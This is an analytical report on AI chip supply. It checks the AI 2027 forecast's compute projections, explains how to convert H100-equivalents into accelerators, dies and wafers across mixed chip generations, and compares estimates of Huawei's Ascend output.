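Dean took the H100 as the standard chip of 2024 and Rubin as that of 2027. Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35 times per year gives a 2.46-fold rise in density over those three years, very close to Dean's forecast of 2.4. Dean also built up the forecast from rumoured plans for Rubin, expecting gains over the B200 of 1.2 times from larger dies, 1.7 times from the move to N3, and 1.1 times from other improvements. These multiply to about 2.2, a little less than the forecast.

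At 16 bits, the forecast was too high. Nvidia did not increase the area of the compute dies, and performance per unit area rose only to twice the H100's, a factor of about 1.26 per year. The gain would be smaller if the area included the I/O dies. At 8 bits, performance per unit area rose 4.4-fold, a factor of 1.64 per year, which is far faster than the trend.

Transistor counts help explain the difference. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, the B200 has 208 billion and Rubin has 336 billion. Each chip provides about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second per billion transistors, so 16-bit performance has grown almost exactly in line with transistor count, which depends on area and the manufacturing process. From the B200 to Rubin, 8-bit performance rose 3.5-fold while transistor count rose only 1.6-fold. Most of that gain must come from chip design, and a forecast that considers only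 TSMC's processes would miss it.

Useful performance may follow 8-bit and 4-bit speed more closely than 16-bit speed. Nvidia projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips, which implies about four times the performance per chip. Dense 8-bit and 4-bit speeds rise 3.5-fold, while 16-bit speed rises only 1.6-fold. The projection is the manufacturer's own and includes improvements in memory and networking. Still, 8-bit speed seems the better single measure for a company that trains and runs its models mostly in 8-bit or shorter formats.

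A Rubin needs about as much compute-die area as a B200. If TSMC's wafer output and yields stayed the same, switching completely from B200 to Rubin would produce about the same number of accelerators, but their total computing capacity would be 1.6 or 3.5 times as high.

### The AI 2027 forecast year by year

Dean's forecast starts from an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023. If that was 60 percent of the market, the whole market was 2 million H100e. Dean puts the average chip's performance per unit area at 0.66 times the H100's, for reasons the next section covers. Dividing 2 million by 0.66 gives the forecast's 3 million H100-sized dies for that year.

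For later years, Dean expected the capacity for packaging and memory to double annually. Dean then divided this growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, and used a rate of about 1.65 for silicon area. With density growing 1.35-fold, output would grow about 2.2-fold per year. The actual entries in the forecast vary around these rates:

| Year | Growth in area | Growth in density | Growth in output | Total stock at year end (millions of H100e) |
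|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.83× | 1.36× | 2.5× | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 1.64× | 1.36× | 2.2× | 18 |
| 2026 | 1.78× | 1.34× | 2.3× | 40 |
| 2027 | 1.56× | 1.46× | 2.4× | 100 |

Density grows faster than the trend in 2027 because Dean expected leading AI companies to automate some chip design and produce a wave of chips specialised for running models. On the trend alone, density would be about 2.2 instead of 2.4, and output about 55 million H100e instead of 60 million. The AI 2027 scenario therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the forecast output for 2027.

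Through 2026, the stock grows by slightly less than each year's output. In 2026, companies add 25 million H100e but the stock rises by 22 million. Dean may have allowed for old chips leaving service, or the difference may come from rounding. In 2027, the stock rises by the full output of 60 million. If an eighth of that output replaced old chips, about the same share as the 2026 gap, the stock would end the year at about 93 million instead of 100 million.

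The forecast doesn't include a number of accelerators, but dividing the total silicon area by the area per accelerator gives one. If all of 2027's silicon went into Rubins, the area of 25 million H100-sized dies would be enough for about 10 million at the size Dean expected, or 12.5 million at twice the H100's area.

### Whether the average chip follows Nvidia's best

Dean assumes that the density of the average accelerator improves at the same rate as that of Nvidia's best. Nvidia makes most of the chips, and Dean argues that its competitors depend on many of the same things, especially TSMC's manufacturing processes.

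A TPU v7 has the performance of 2.3 H100s and about 1,400 square millimetres of logic, according to Morgan Stanley's figures. Its performance per square millimetre is therefore 1.34 times the H100's, slightly higher than the B200's. Huawei cannot use TSMC's latest processes, and its Ascend 950DT has only about half the H100's performance per square millimetre, but Huawei's output is too small to lower the world average by much.

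The assumption is less reliable on timing, because companies keep buying older chips after a new one appears. This hardly mattered in 2025, because Hopper chips had a density of 1 and the B200 had a density of 1.25, so even a large share of Hopper chips would not have lowered Dean's average of 1.22 for that year by much. The gap between Rubin and its predecessors is much wider, so the average now depends heavily on how quickly Nvidia's customers switch.

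Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecast of 5.5 million B300s, 2.1 million Rubins and 2.0 million H200s allows a rough test of Dean's 1.64. The total is probably too high (see the previous section), but the proportions may be about right. Rubins would account for 24 percent of the logic area. Weighted by area, the chips' average performance density is 1.3 times the H100's at 16 bits and 1.9 times at 8 bits. Using each chip's highest TPP, which includes the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic, the average is 2.3 times. Dean's figure is within this range, but too high for 16-bit work and too low for the shorter formats.

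For 2027, Dean's average of 2.4 is out of reach at 16 bits with these chips, since even Rubin has only twice the H100's density. If every accelerator were a Rubin, 25 million H100-sized dies would provide about 50 million H100e, not 60 million. At 8 bits, Rubins would need to take up a little under 40 percent of the silicon to bring the average to 2.4, if the rest went into B300s. That seems quite achievable. (How the forecast compares with later estimates of output is a matter for the section on uncertainty.)

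### When memory bandwidth is the limit

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. In a simple model in which the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long a task takes:

> time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, for a total of 100 gigabytes. To generate one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes and perform about 200 billion operations. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, so the reading takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.1 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

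Nvidia's product page lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, though the company's July 2026 article on the chip's architecture gives up to 22. At 19.2, the reading takes 5.2 milliseconds, so Rubin would do this task four times as fast as an H200. Rubin's 8-bit peak speed is 8.8 times the H200's, so an estimate in H100e would overstate its advantage on this task more than twofold.

Companies reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 200 users on an H200 and 460 on a Rubin. But the chip must also store and read intermediate results for each user's text, called the KV cache. This cache grows with the number of users and the length of their texts, so serving more users together doesn't remove the memory limit entirely. Nvidia describes the token-by-token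 phase as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound".

Training and the first reading of a user's prompt involve many more calculations for each byte, so peak speed is a better guide there. Chips still fall well short of that peak, and Dean assumes they achieve 40 percent of it. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, a count in H100e would not change. The count becomes misleading when arithmetic improves faster than memory. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 8.8 times the H100's, but its memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second is only about 5.7 times the H100's.

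Dean uses TPP for the production forecast but memory bandwidth to calculate how many copies of an AI model a company could run. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also adds a bandwidth test, allowing case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is close to both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6 terabytes per second. The H200 is further below them. It has over 40 percent more bandwidth than the H100, an improvement that neither TPP nor performance density measures.

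## Adjusting for older, cut-down and mixed chips

Assuming that every chip was an H100 leads an analyst to underestimate the wafers and accelerators behind a year's output in H100-equivalents (H100e). An older or deliberately weakened chip can use as much silicon as an H100 but do far less work. Based on the AI 2027 forecast's figures for 2023, this assumption could miss half of Nvidia's accelerators.

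The correct conversions divide by the average chip's performance and density, both measured relative to the H100:

> accelerators = H100e ÷ performance per chip
>
> area in H100-sized dies = H100e ÷ performance density

### The A100 and the V100

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data gives the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's A100 as 624 trillion operations per second. The H100's is 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100. The ratio is the same at 16 bits, where both chips run half as fast. The A100's die, at 826 square millimetres, is slightly larger than the H100's, so the A100 has 0.31 times the H100's performance per unit of area.

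About 3.2 million A100s provide one million H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute, and their dies have about the same total area as 3.2 million H100 dies. Estimating that area from the H100's performance per area would give less than a third of it.

The ratio of the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017, to the H100 depends on whether speed is measured at 16 or 8 bits. The V100's die is 815 square millimetres, almost the same size as the H100's, and its 16-bit speed is 125 trillion operations per second, or 0.13 of an H100's. Most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the V100 runs half as fast because its specialised matrix units don't support 8-bit numbers. Its 8-bit speed is about 63 trillion operations per second, or 0.03 of an H100's. A million V100s could thus count as 126,000 H100e by 16-bit speed or 32,000 by 8-bit speed.

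For the V100, 16-bit speed is the better choice because its owners would normally use the format it runs fastest. TPP, which takes a chip's best score across formats, also uses the V100's 16-bit speed.

Peak speed may still overstate the performance of older chips relative to newer ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that, by its index of inference performance, the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. This suggests that newer chips have improved more at running agents than their 8-bit speeds indicate.

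### Rebuilding the estimate for 2023

Of the 1.2 million H100e in Dean's estimate of Nvidia's 2023 shipments, 650,000 were actual H100s. The rest came mainly from A100s and two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. These two have slower links to other chips than the A100 and H100 but the same peak speed for AI work, so an A800 counts as 0.315 H100e and an H800 as 1.

If the 550,000 H100e were all A100s and A800s, they were about 1.75 million chips, which would bring Nvidia's total to 2.4 million. Each H800 in the mix replaces about 3.2 of the older chips:

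| H800s assumed | A100s and A800s | All Nvidia accelerators | Average density (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 million | 2.40 million | 0.50 |
| 116,000 | 1.38 million | 2.14 million | 0.55 |
| 275,000 | 0.87 million | 1.80 million | 0.66 |

The figure of 116,000 H800s comes from the quarterly data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. Reaching the average density of 0.66 that Dean uses for 2023 would take more than twice as many H800s.

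Dean's 0.66 covers the whole market, including Google's TPUs. If every chip had the density of either an H100 or an A100, the share of area in H100-class chips, s, would follow from:

> s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.31 = 0.66

This gives an s of about 0.51. About 1.5 million of Dean's 3 million H100-sized dies would then be H100-class, but Dean counts only 650,000 H100s. H800s and other companies' chips would have to supply almost 900,000 more. Google's TPUs probably could not have supplied them. The TPU v5e, Google's main chip in the second half of 2023, has a fifth of the H100's 8-bit performance. To match the H100's performance per area, its die would have to be only about 160 square millimetres, not much larger than a single memory stack.

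Dean doesn't explain the 0.66. It may come from running the 1.35-fold annual trend backwards from 2024, since 0.9 divided by 1.35 is 0.67. A weighting error would also give a similar number. H100s supplied 54 percent of Nvidia's capacity in Dean's estimate, and averaging the two densities with capacity shares as weights gives 0.68. But the weights should be shares of area, which give 0.50 if there were no H800s. Dividing total capacity by total area is the safest way to avoid this error.

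Epoch AI's later estimates give Nvidia nearly the same capacity in 2023 from about half as many accelerators:

| Nvidia in 2023 | Dean, assuming no H800s | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 650,000 | 889,000 |
| H800s | – | 116,000 |
| A100s and A800s | 1.75 million | 286,000 |
| All accelerators | 2.40 million | 1.29 million |
| Capacity (H100e) | 1.20 million | 1.10 million |
| Area (H100-sized dies) | 2.42 million | 1.30 million |
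| Average density | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Revenue alone isn't enough to determine which mix is right. At $12,000 per A100 and $30,000 per H100, Dean's mix implies revenue of $40.5 billion, close to the $38.9 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre computing in the fiscal year ending in January 2024. Nvidia's comments fit Epoch AI's mix better. According to Epoch AI, H100 revenue was already "much higher than A100" revenue by January 2023, and by September Nvidia described the A100's generation as at its "tail end".

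Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s in its quarter from August to October 2023. Epoch AI's data imply about 420,000 for the same months, including the Chinese versions. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* attributes the whole figure to the H100, although the article mentions both chips. An analyst who took the headline literally would overstate capacity for that quarter.

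Adding Google's TPUs to Epoch AI's figures brings the average density closer to Dean's 0.66. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 1.0 million TPUs in 2023, equal to 193,000 H100e. If the average TPU used half as much logic silicon as an H100, Nvidia and Google together used the equivalent of 1.8 million H100 dies, at an average density of 0.71. Dean's figure is therefore plausible for the whole market, though it doesn't fit the mix of Nvidia chips in Dean's notes.

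### Matching chips to their process node

Dean's estimate of a 3 percent share of N5 and N3 capacity is based on 2 million H100-sized chips, while the main table has 3 million. Dean reasons that TPUs are less powerful than H100s but also smaller, while older Nvidia chips use more silicon for their performance. But equating 2 million H100e with 2 million H100-sized chips implies that average performance per area matches the H100's, which contradicts the table's figure of 0.66 times the H100's.

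A more serious problem is that both figures include A100s and A800s, which TSMC made on N7. The table shows the share recalculated for different counts, with total capacity held at Dean's 70 million H100-sized chips.

| What is counted | H100-sized dies | Share of N5 and N3 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's wafer note | 2.0 million | 2.9% |
| Dean's main table | 3.0 million | 4.3% |
| Dean's H100s only | 0.65 million | 0.9% |
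| Epoch AI's H100s and H800s, by date of sale | 1.0 million | 1.4% |
| Epoch AI's Hopper chips, by date of wafer | 1.5 million | 2.1% |
| The same, plus TPU v5e | 2.0 million | 2.9% |

The last two rows count chips by when TSMC finished their wafers, using the ten-week lag in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components data. Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2024, ten times as many as a year earlier, so moving most of them back into 2023 greatly raises that year's count. The same shift adds about 100,000 dies from the H20, another Hopper chip for China.

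The last row also assumes that a v5e used half as much silicon as an H100 and that TSMC made it on N5, as Epoch AI's wafer model implies. The result is almost exactly Dean's 3 percent, but mostly by luck. Dean included N7 chips that should have been left out, and the growth in H100 and TPU sales in early 2024 offsets that error.

The A100s need a separate calculation against N7 capacity. At 28 chips per wafer, Dean's count of 1.75 million would have taken about 62,000 N7 wafers, and Epoch AI's count of 286,000 would have taken about 10,000. An analyst therefore has to settle the product mix before estimating how much N7 capacity went to AI.

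Node matching matters again in 2026 because Nvidia is moving to N3. Rubins make up only about 24 percent of the logic area in Morgan Stanley's forecast, so comparing all of that area with N3 capacity would overstate Nvidia's use of N3 for compute dies about fourfold.

### The H20

The H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, has 15% of the H100's performance on a die of the same size. A wafer that yields 40 working dies therefore provides 40 H100e if the dies are sold as H100s, but 6 if they are sold as H20s.

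Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s in 2024. They made up 24 percent of the logic area in the Nvidia accelerators sold that year, but only 4 percent of the computing capacity. Including them lowers the average performance per area of Nvidia's accelerators from 1.03 to 0.82 times the H100's. An analyst who multiplied Nvidia's total logic area by the H100's performance per area would overstate its computing capacity by more than a fifth.

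Dean's threshold excludes the H20, which is reasonable for estimating computing capacity because little is lost, but it undercounts wafer use. At 40 dies per wafer, the 960,000 H20 dies would have taken about 24,000 N5 wafers, along with packaging and memory that Nvidia could have used for H100s. An estimate of wafer use should include these dies and the H20s that Nvidia made but could not sell.

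Nvidia may have needed fewer new wafers than that. The H20 uses far fewer of the die's computing units than the H100, so Nvidia could have made some H20s from dies with too many faulty units to sell as H100s. Nvidia has not said whether it did. Counting a new die for every H20 therefore gives an upper estimate of the extra silicon.

Lists of the largest buyers can hide the same difference in performance. Fortune (2024) reported Omdia's estimates that Tencent and ByteDance each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024, slightly more than Meta's 224,000. If the Chinese purchases were all H20s, each company acquired about 34,000 H100e, less than a sixth of Meta's total. For 2023, Omdia listed 50,000 H100s for Tencent, but Palazzolo's *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* describes Omdia's chart as covering both H100s and H800s. Tencent's chips were probably H800s, each of which counts as a full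 H100e.

### Smaller custom chips

Many of the chips that Google and Amazon have designed for their own data centres are much smaller and cheaper than Nvidia's. This table uses the 8-bit ratios in Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | Performance (H100 = 1) | Chips per million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.14 | 7.2 million |
| TPU v5e | 0.20 | 5.0 million |
| TPU v5p | 0.46 | 2.2 million |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 1.1 million |
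| TPU v7 | 2.33 | 0.4 million |
| Trainium1 | 0.19 | 5.2 million |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.5 million |

A million H100e of Google's chips could be between 400,000 and 7 million accelerators, depending on the generation. In 2023 Google received almost 800,000 v5es, nearly as many as the H100s Nvidia sold, but the v5es provided less than a fifth as much computing power.

The number format also affects the v4, the oldest TPU in the table. It has the same speed at 8 and 16 bits, so it counts as 0.28 of an H100 by 16-bit speed and half that by 8-bit speed. Dean's estimates use TPP, which would give the v4 the higher value.

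These ratios don't measure silicon area. Estimating that requires each chip's die size, which Google and Amazon often don't publish. Assuming that a small chip matches the H100's performance per area usually underestimates its area, while assuming that it has an H100-sized die greatly overestimates it. For the v5e, these assumptions give 0.2 and 1 H100-sized dies per chip, respectively. If the true figure is about 0.5, both are wrong by a factor of two or more.

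Shipment estimates for weak chips can be very uncertain without much effect on the estimate of total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received between 200,000 and 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024. The difference of 800,000 chips is more than three times Nvidia's Blackwell sales that year, but it amounts to only about 150,000 H100 equivalents.

### Changeovers within a year

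A year's average can be badly wrong if it is based on one quarter's product mix. In Epoch AI's data, A100s and A800s made up 58 percent of Nvidia's accelerators in the first quarter of 2023 and only 5 percent in the fourth. The average capacity of an accelerator rose from 0.60 to 0.96 of an H100's. Applying the first quarter's mix to all 1.29 million accelerators sold that year would underestimate their total capacity by 29 percent, and applying the fourth quarter's would overestimate it by 14 percent.

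Averaging the four quarterly ratios equally doesn't work either. It gives 0.80, but the true average, weighted by each quarter's sales, is 0.85, because Nvidia sold three times as many accelerators in the last quarter as in the first.

Google switches chip generations faster than Nvidia. Epoch AI believes a TPU production line moves from one generation to the next with little overlap, although Google may make a training chip and a cheaper inference chip in parallel. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, as the v6e replaced the v5e, Google's deliveries fell by about 2 percent in units but rose by 55 percent in computing capacity.

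Because the changeovers are so abrupt, their assumed timing has a large effect. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a January 2026 revision that moved several changeovers, made them quicker, and slightly changed Broadcom's assumed profit margins. The revision raised the estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 percent, but the number of TPUs by only 5 percent and their total cost by 3 percent. Epoch AI estimates TPU numbers from Google's spending, and a v6e costs about 1.5 times as much as a v5e but performs 4.7 times as many operations. Spending data can therefore give a fairly stable count of TPUs but a very uncertain estimate of their capacity.

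### Which chips to count

Counts of "AI chips" for the same year can differ by millions because analysts include different products. TechInsights, another research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023*. This is almost three times Epoch AI's figure of 1.29 million. Divided by TechInsights' count, Nvidia's computing revenue is only about $10,000 per GPU, a third of the price of an H100, so the count must include many cheaper cards. Epoch AI counts only the flagship chips, which excludes products such as the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU.

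CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* adds that TechInsights counted 2 million TPUs and 500,000 accelerators from other companies, out of about 6.3 million in total. Epoch AI's total for Nvidia and Google is 2.3 million. The cut-off may not explain the whole gap, because TechInsights and Epoch AI also disagree about how many TPUs Google received.

A formal threshold makes a count easier to reproduce, but it can split a company's products in unexpected ways. The A100 meets Dean's threshold, with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6, while the V100 and H20 fall short on both measures. A strict reading also excludes the TPU v5e, with a TPP of about 3,150, and Trainium1, with about 3,040, because the minimum is 4,000. Applying the rule to Epoch AI's figures for 2023 would remove 35 percent of the accelerators from Nvidia and Google but only 12 percent of the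 capacity.

Dean appears not to have applied the rule strictly to TPUs. The forecast attributes about 40 percent of the 2023 market, or 800,000 H100e, mostly to Google. In Epoch AI's data, the TPUs that pass the threshold provided only about 34,000 H100e that year, and all TPUs together provided 193,000.

Epoch AI's list omits Meta's MTIA chips, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes that the missing chips together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Most of these are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's performance, so including them could raise the number of accelerators considerably without changing capacity much.

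The right performance cut-off depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Leaving out weak chips has little effect on an estimate of total computing capacity. An estimate of wafer use should include every AI chip made on the relevant node, whatever its performance. No cut-off is clearly correct for counting accelerators, so a total means little unless the analyst states the cut-off.

### A procedure for a mixed year

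The steps below use Nvidia's accelerators in 2024 as an example, with unit counts from Epoch AI.

1. **Decide which chips count.** The example includes the H20, because the aim is to estimate wafers as well as capacity.
2. **List sales by chip and quarter.** If only a total in H100e is available, divide it by the average performance per chip, weighted by each chip's share of units. In Dean's version of 2023 without H800s, 27 percent of the units were H100s and 73 percent were A100-class, for an average of 0.50. Dividing 1.2 million H100e by 0.50 gives 2.4 million accelerators.
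3. **Convert units into capacity.** Use one number format throughout, and check that it suits the older chips. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* has data on more than 180 accelerators.
4. **Convert units into area, separately for each node.** Multiply units by the number of dies and the size of each die. All of Nvidia's 2024 chips in the example use the N5 family, and a B200 counts as two H100-sized dies.
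5. **Move sales back to the date of the wafers, and add unsold chips.** The example assigns 77 percent of each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It also adds about 300,000 H20s that Nvidia never sold but whose wafers TSMC probably finished in 2024.
6. **Divide by working dies per wafer and by packaging yield.** Compare the result only with supply on the same node.

| Nvidia, 2024 (millions) | Units sold | H100e sold | H100-sized dies sold | H100-sized dies, by date of wafer |
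|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| H20 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| B200 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Total | 3.84 | 3.32 | 4.04 | 5.14 |

With 40 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97 percent, the 5.14 million dies needed about 132,000 wafers. Epoch AI's estimate, 5.4 percent of world supply, is about 135,000. Both results start from the same sales figures, so their agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic. Treating the 3.32 million H100e as actual H100s would have given about 86,000 wafers, roughly a third too few. Most of that error comes from timing, because TSMC had already made the wafers for many of the B200s that Nvidia sold in early 2025.

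## Huawei's output: estimates without sales figures

Analysts can estimate Nvidia's accelerator shipments starting from its quarterly revenue, but Huawei publishes no comparable figure for its Ascend line. They have to estimate Huawei's output mostly from the logic dies, wafers and memory it could obtain. The best-supported estimates are about 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Memory has probably limited production in both years.

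Until 2026 the line consisted mainly of the 910B and the 910C. The 910B has one logic die of about 665 square millimetres and 64 gigabytes of HBM. The 910C has two of the same dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM.

### What dies, wafers and memory each allow

The most detailed public account, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025.

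Most of Huawei's logic dies came from a stockpile. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, that would be 50,000 wafers, and each would have to supply 58 usable dies to reach 2.9 million. About 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so the yield would have to be 72 percent. That is high for such a large die but possible on a mature process, so the two figures are compatible.

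The accelerators that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2.0 million dies. Even if a fifth of the packages had failed, Huawei would have needed only 2.5 million dies, so TSMC's dies alone could have been enough for both years.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to supply the dies once the stockpile runs out. Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity for chips at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Only a fairly small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, because phone processors are smaller, yield better and make more business sense for SMIC.

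SMIC doesn't publish its yields. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137 square millimetre Kirin phone processors work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of 800 square millimetre dies working. Under the Poisson model, the yield for a 910C die would be 18 percent, or about 14 working dies per wafer. At that yield, a tenth of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 would be enough for 380,000 910Cs a year, and all of it for 3.8 million.

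Patel and colleagues' claim in the SemiAnalysis article that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month" fails this kind of check. Even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of this size. At 14 working dies per wafer, the output would be 280,000 a month or 3.4 million a year, so they may have meant millions per year.

Memory came from a second stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including the 7 million it shipped just before the US restrictions took effect. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. CXMT, China's main memory maker, was expected to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

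| Input | Quantity | 910Cs it allows |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million, once | 1.45 million |
| A tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers | 54,000 a year | 0.4 million a year |
| All of SMIC's advanced wafers | 540,000 a year | 3.8 million a year |
| Foreign HBM | 13 million stacks, once | 1.6 million |
| CXMT's HBM, 2026 forecast | 2 million stacks a year | 0.25 million a year |

SMIC can shift wafers from phone processors to Ascend, but Huawei has no similar way to get more HBM. Patel and colleagues therefore expected HBM to be the limit on Ascend production. They thought that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

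The 5 million figure looks feasible only if Ascend chips used nearly all of SMIC's capacity. Five million 910Cs need 10 million dies. If SMIC's capacity grew steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, it would process about 630,000 wafers in 2026, and each wafer would have to yield about 16 good dies, which is close to the 14 in the calculation above.

### Whether the 2025 totals count the same thing

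Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ fourfold. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 Ascend accelerators. The research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, half of them 910Bs and half 910Cs. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because it considered SemiAnalysis's estimate the most detailed. Epoch AI's total therefore does not independently support SemiAnalysis's.

Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would have up to a million dies in 2025 and would make about 300,000 910Cs, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The die total includes inventory, so adding it to TSMC's 2.9 million would probably count some dies twice.

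| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Accelerators | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | – |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Bloomberg's sources | – | 300,000 | – | up to 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.40 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |

Bloomberg's figures are close to Bernstein's. The 300,000 910Cs use 600,000 dies, leaving up to 400,000 for 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 accelerators. Bernstein and SemiAnalysis disagree mainly over the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. Bernstein's total is only 13 percent lower than SemiAnalysis's, but with Epoch AI's performance figures it comes to about 390,000 H100e, almost 30 percent less than SemiAnalysis's 550,000.

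The Commerce Department's 200,000 can hardly be Huawei's total shipments. The market research firm IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei also reportedly earned $7.5 billion from AI chips that year. At 200,000 units, that would be $37,500 each, nearly twice the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer and better Ascend. The figure would still be too low if it counted dies, because 200,000 dies would make at most 200,000 accelerators.

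Epoch AI suggests that the figure may cover only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. This also seems unlikely if the memory must also be Chinese, because CXMT's forecast HBM output for all of 2026 would support only about 250,000 910Cs, and CXMT made far less in 2025. The figure would make more sense as a count of accelerators with Chinese logic dies and foreign memory. At 14 working dies per wafer, 200,000 910Cs would take about 29,000 SMIC wafers, or 5 percent of SMIC's capacity at the end of the year.

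It could also be a count of sales to outside customers. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with another 100,000 reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Estimates for 2024 are closer together. Epoch AI lists three between 400,000 and 450,000 for the 910B, and an outlier of 200,000 from the Financial Times.

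### Why output rose in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They expected production to then fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs in 2026, the most that CXMT's memory could support. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million accelerators by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support. The 950PR and 950DT in the table are two versions of Huawei's new Ascend 950.

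| Memory source | Chip | Epoch AI, 2026 | Patel and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | none |
| Remaining foreign stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | none |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 250,000–300,000 (as 910Cs) |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | none |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 250,000–300,000 |

Epoch AI is more pessimistic than SemiAnalysis about the supply of Chinese HBM, although their estimates look almost the same. A 950DT has four stacks, so 240,000 of them contain about a million stacks, half of what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make. Packaging losses and sales to other Chinese designers account for part of the difference.

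Most of the increase comes from Huawei's decision to divide the work between two chips. One of them can use slower, more ordinary memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. This chip, the 950PR, specialises in processing the user's prompt, where memory bandwidth matters less. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, which CXMT already made in quantity. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

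Half of the 1.5 million, the estimated 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than a measured supply of memory. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Both figures may draw on the same company plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million. The chips it made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including those lost in the 20 percent of packages that failed. That leaves 2.8 million in the stockpile. At the same failure rate, each finished 910C takes ten stacks, so that was enough for 280,000 chips. Memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

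The result depends heavily on which chips used the stockpile. If all the chips SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 used it, Huawei went through about 10 million stacks and had enough left for fewer than 40,000 910Cs. This may be partly why Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out.

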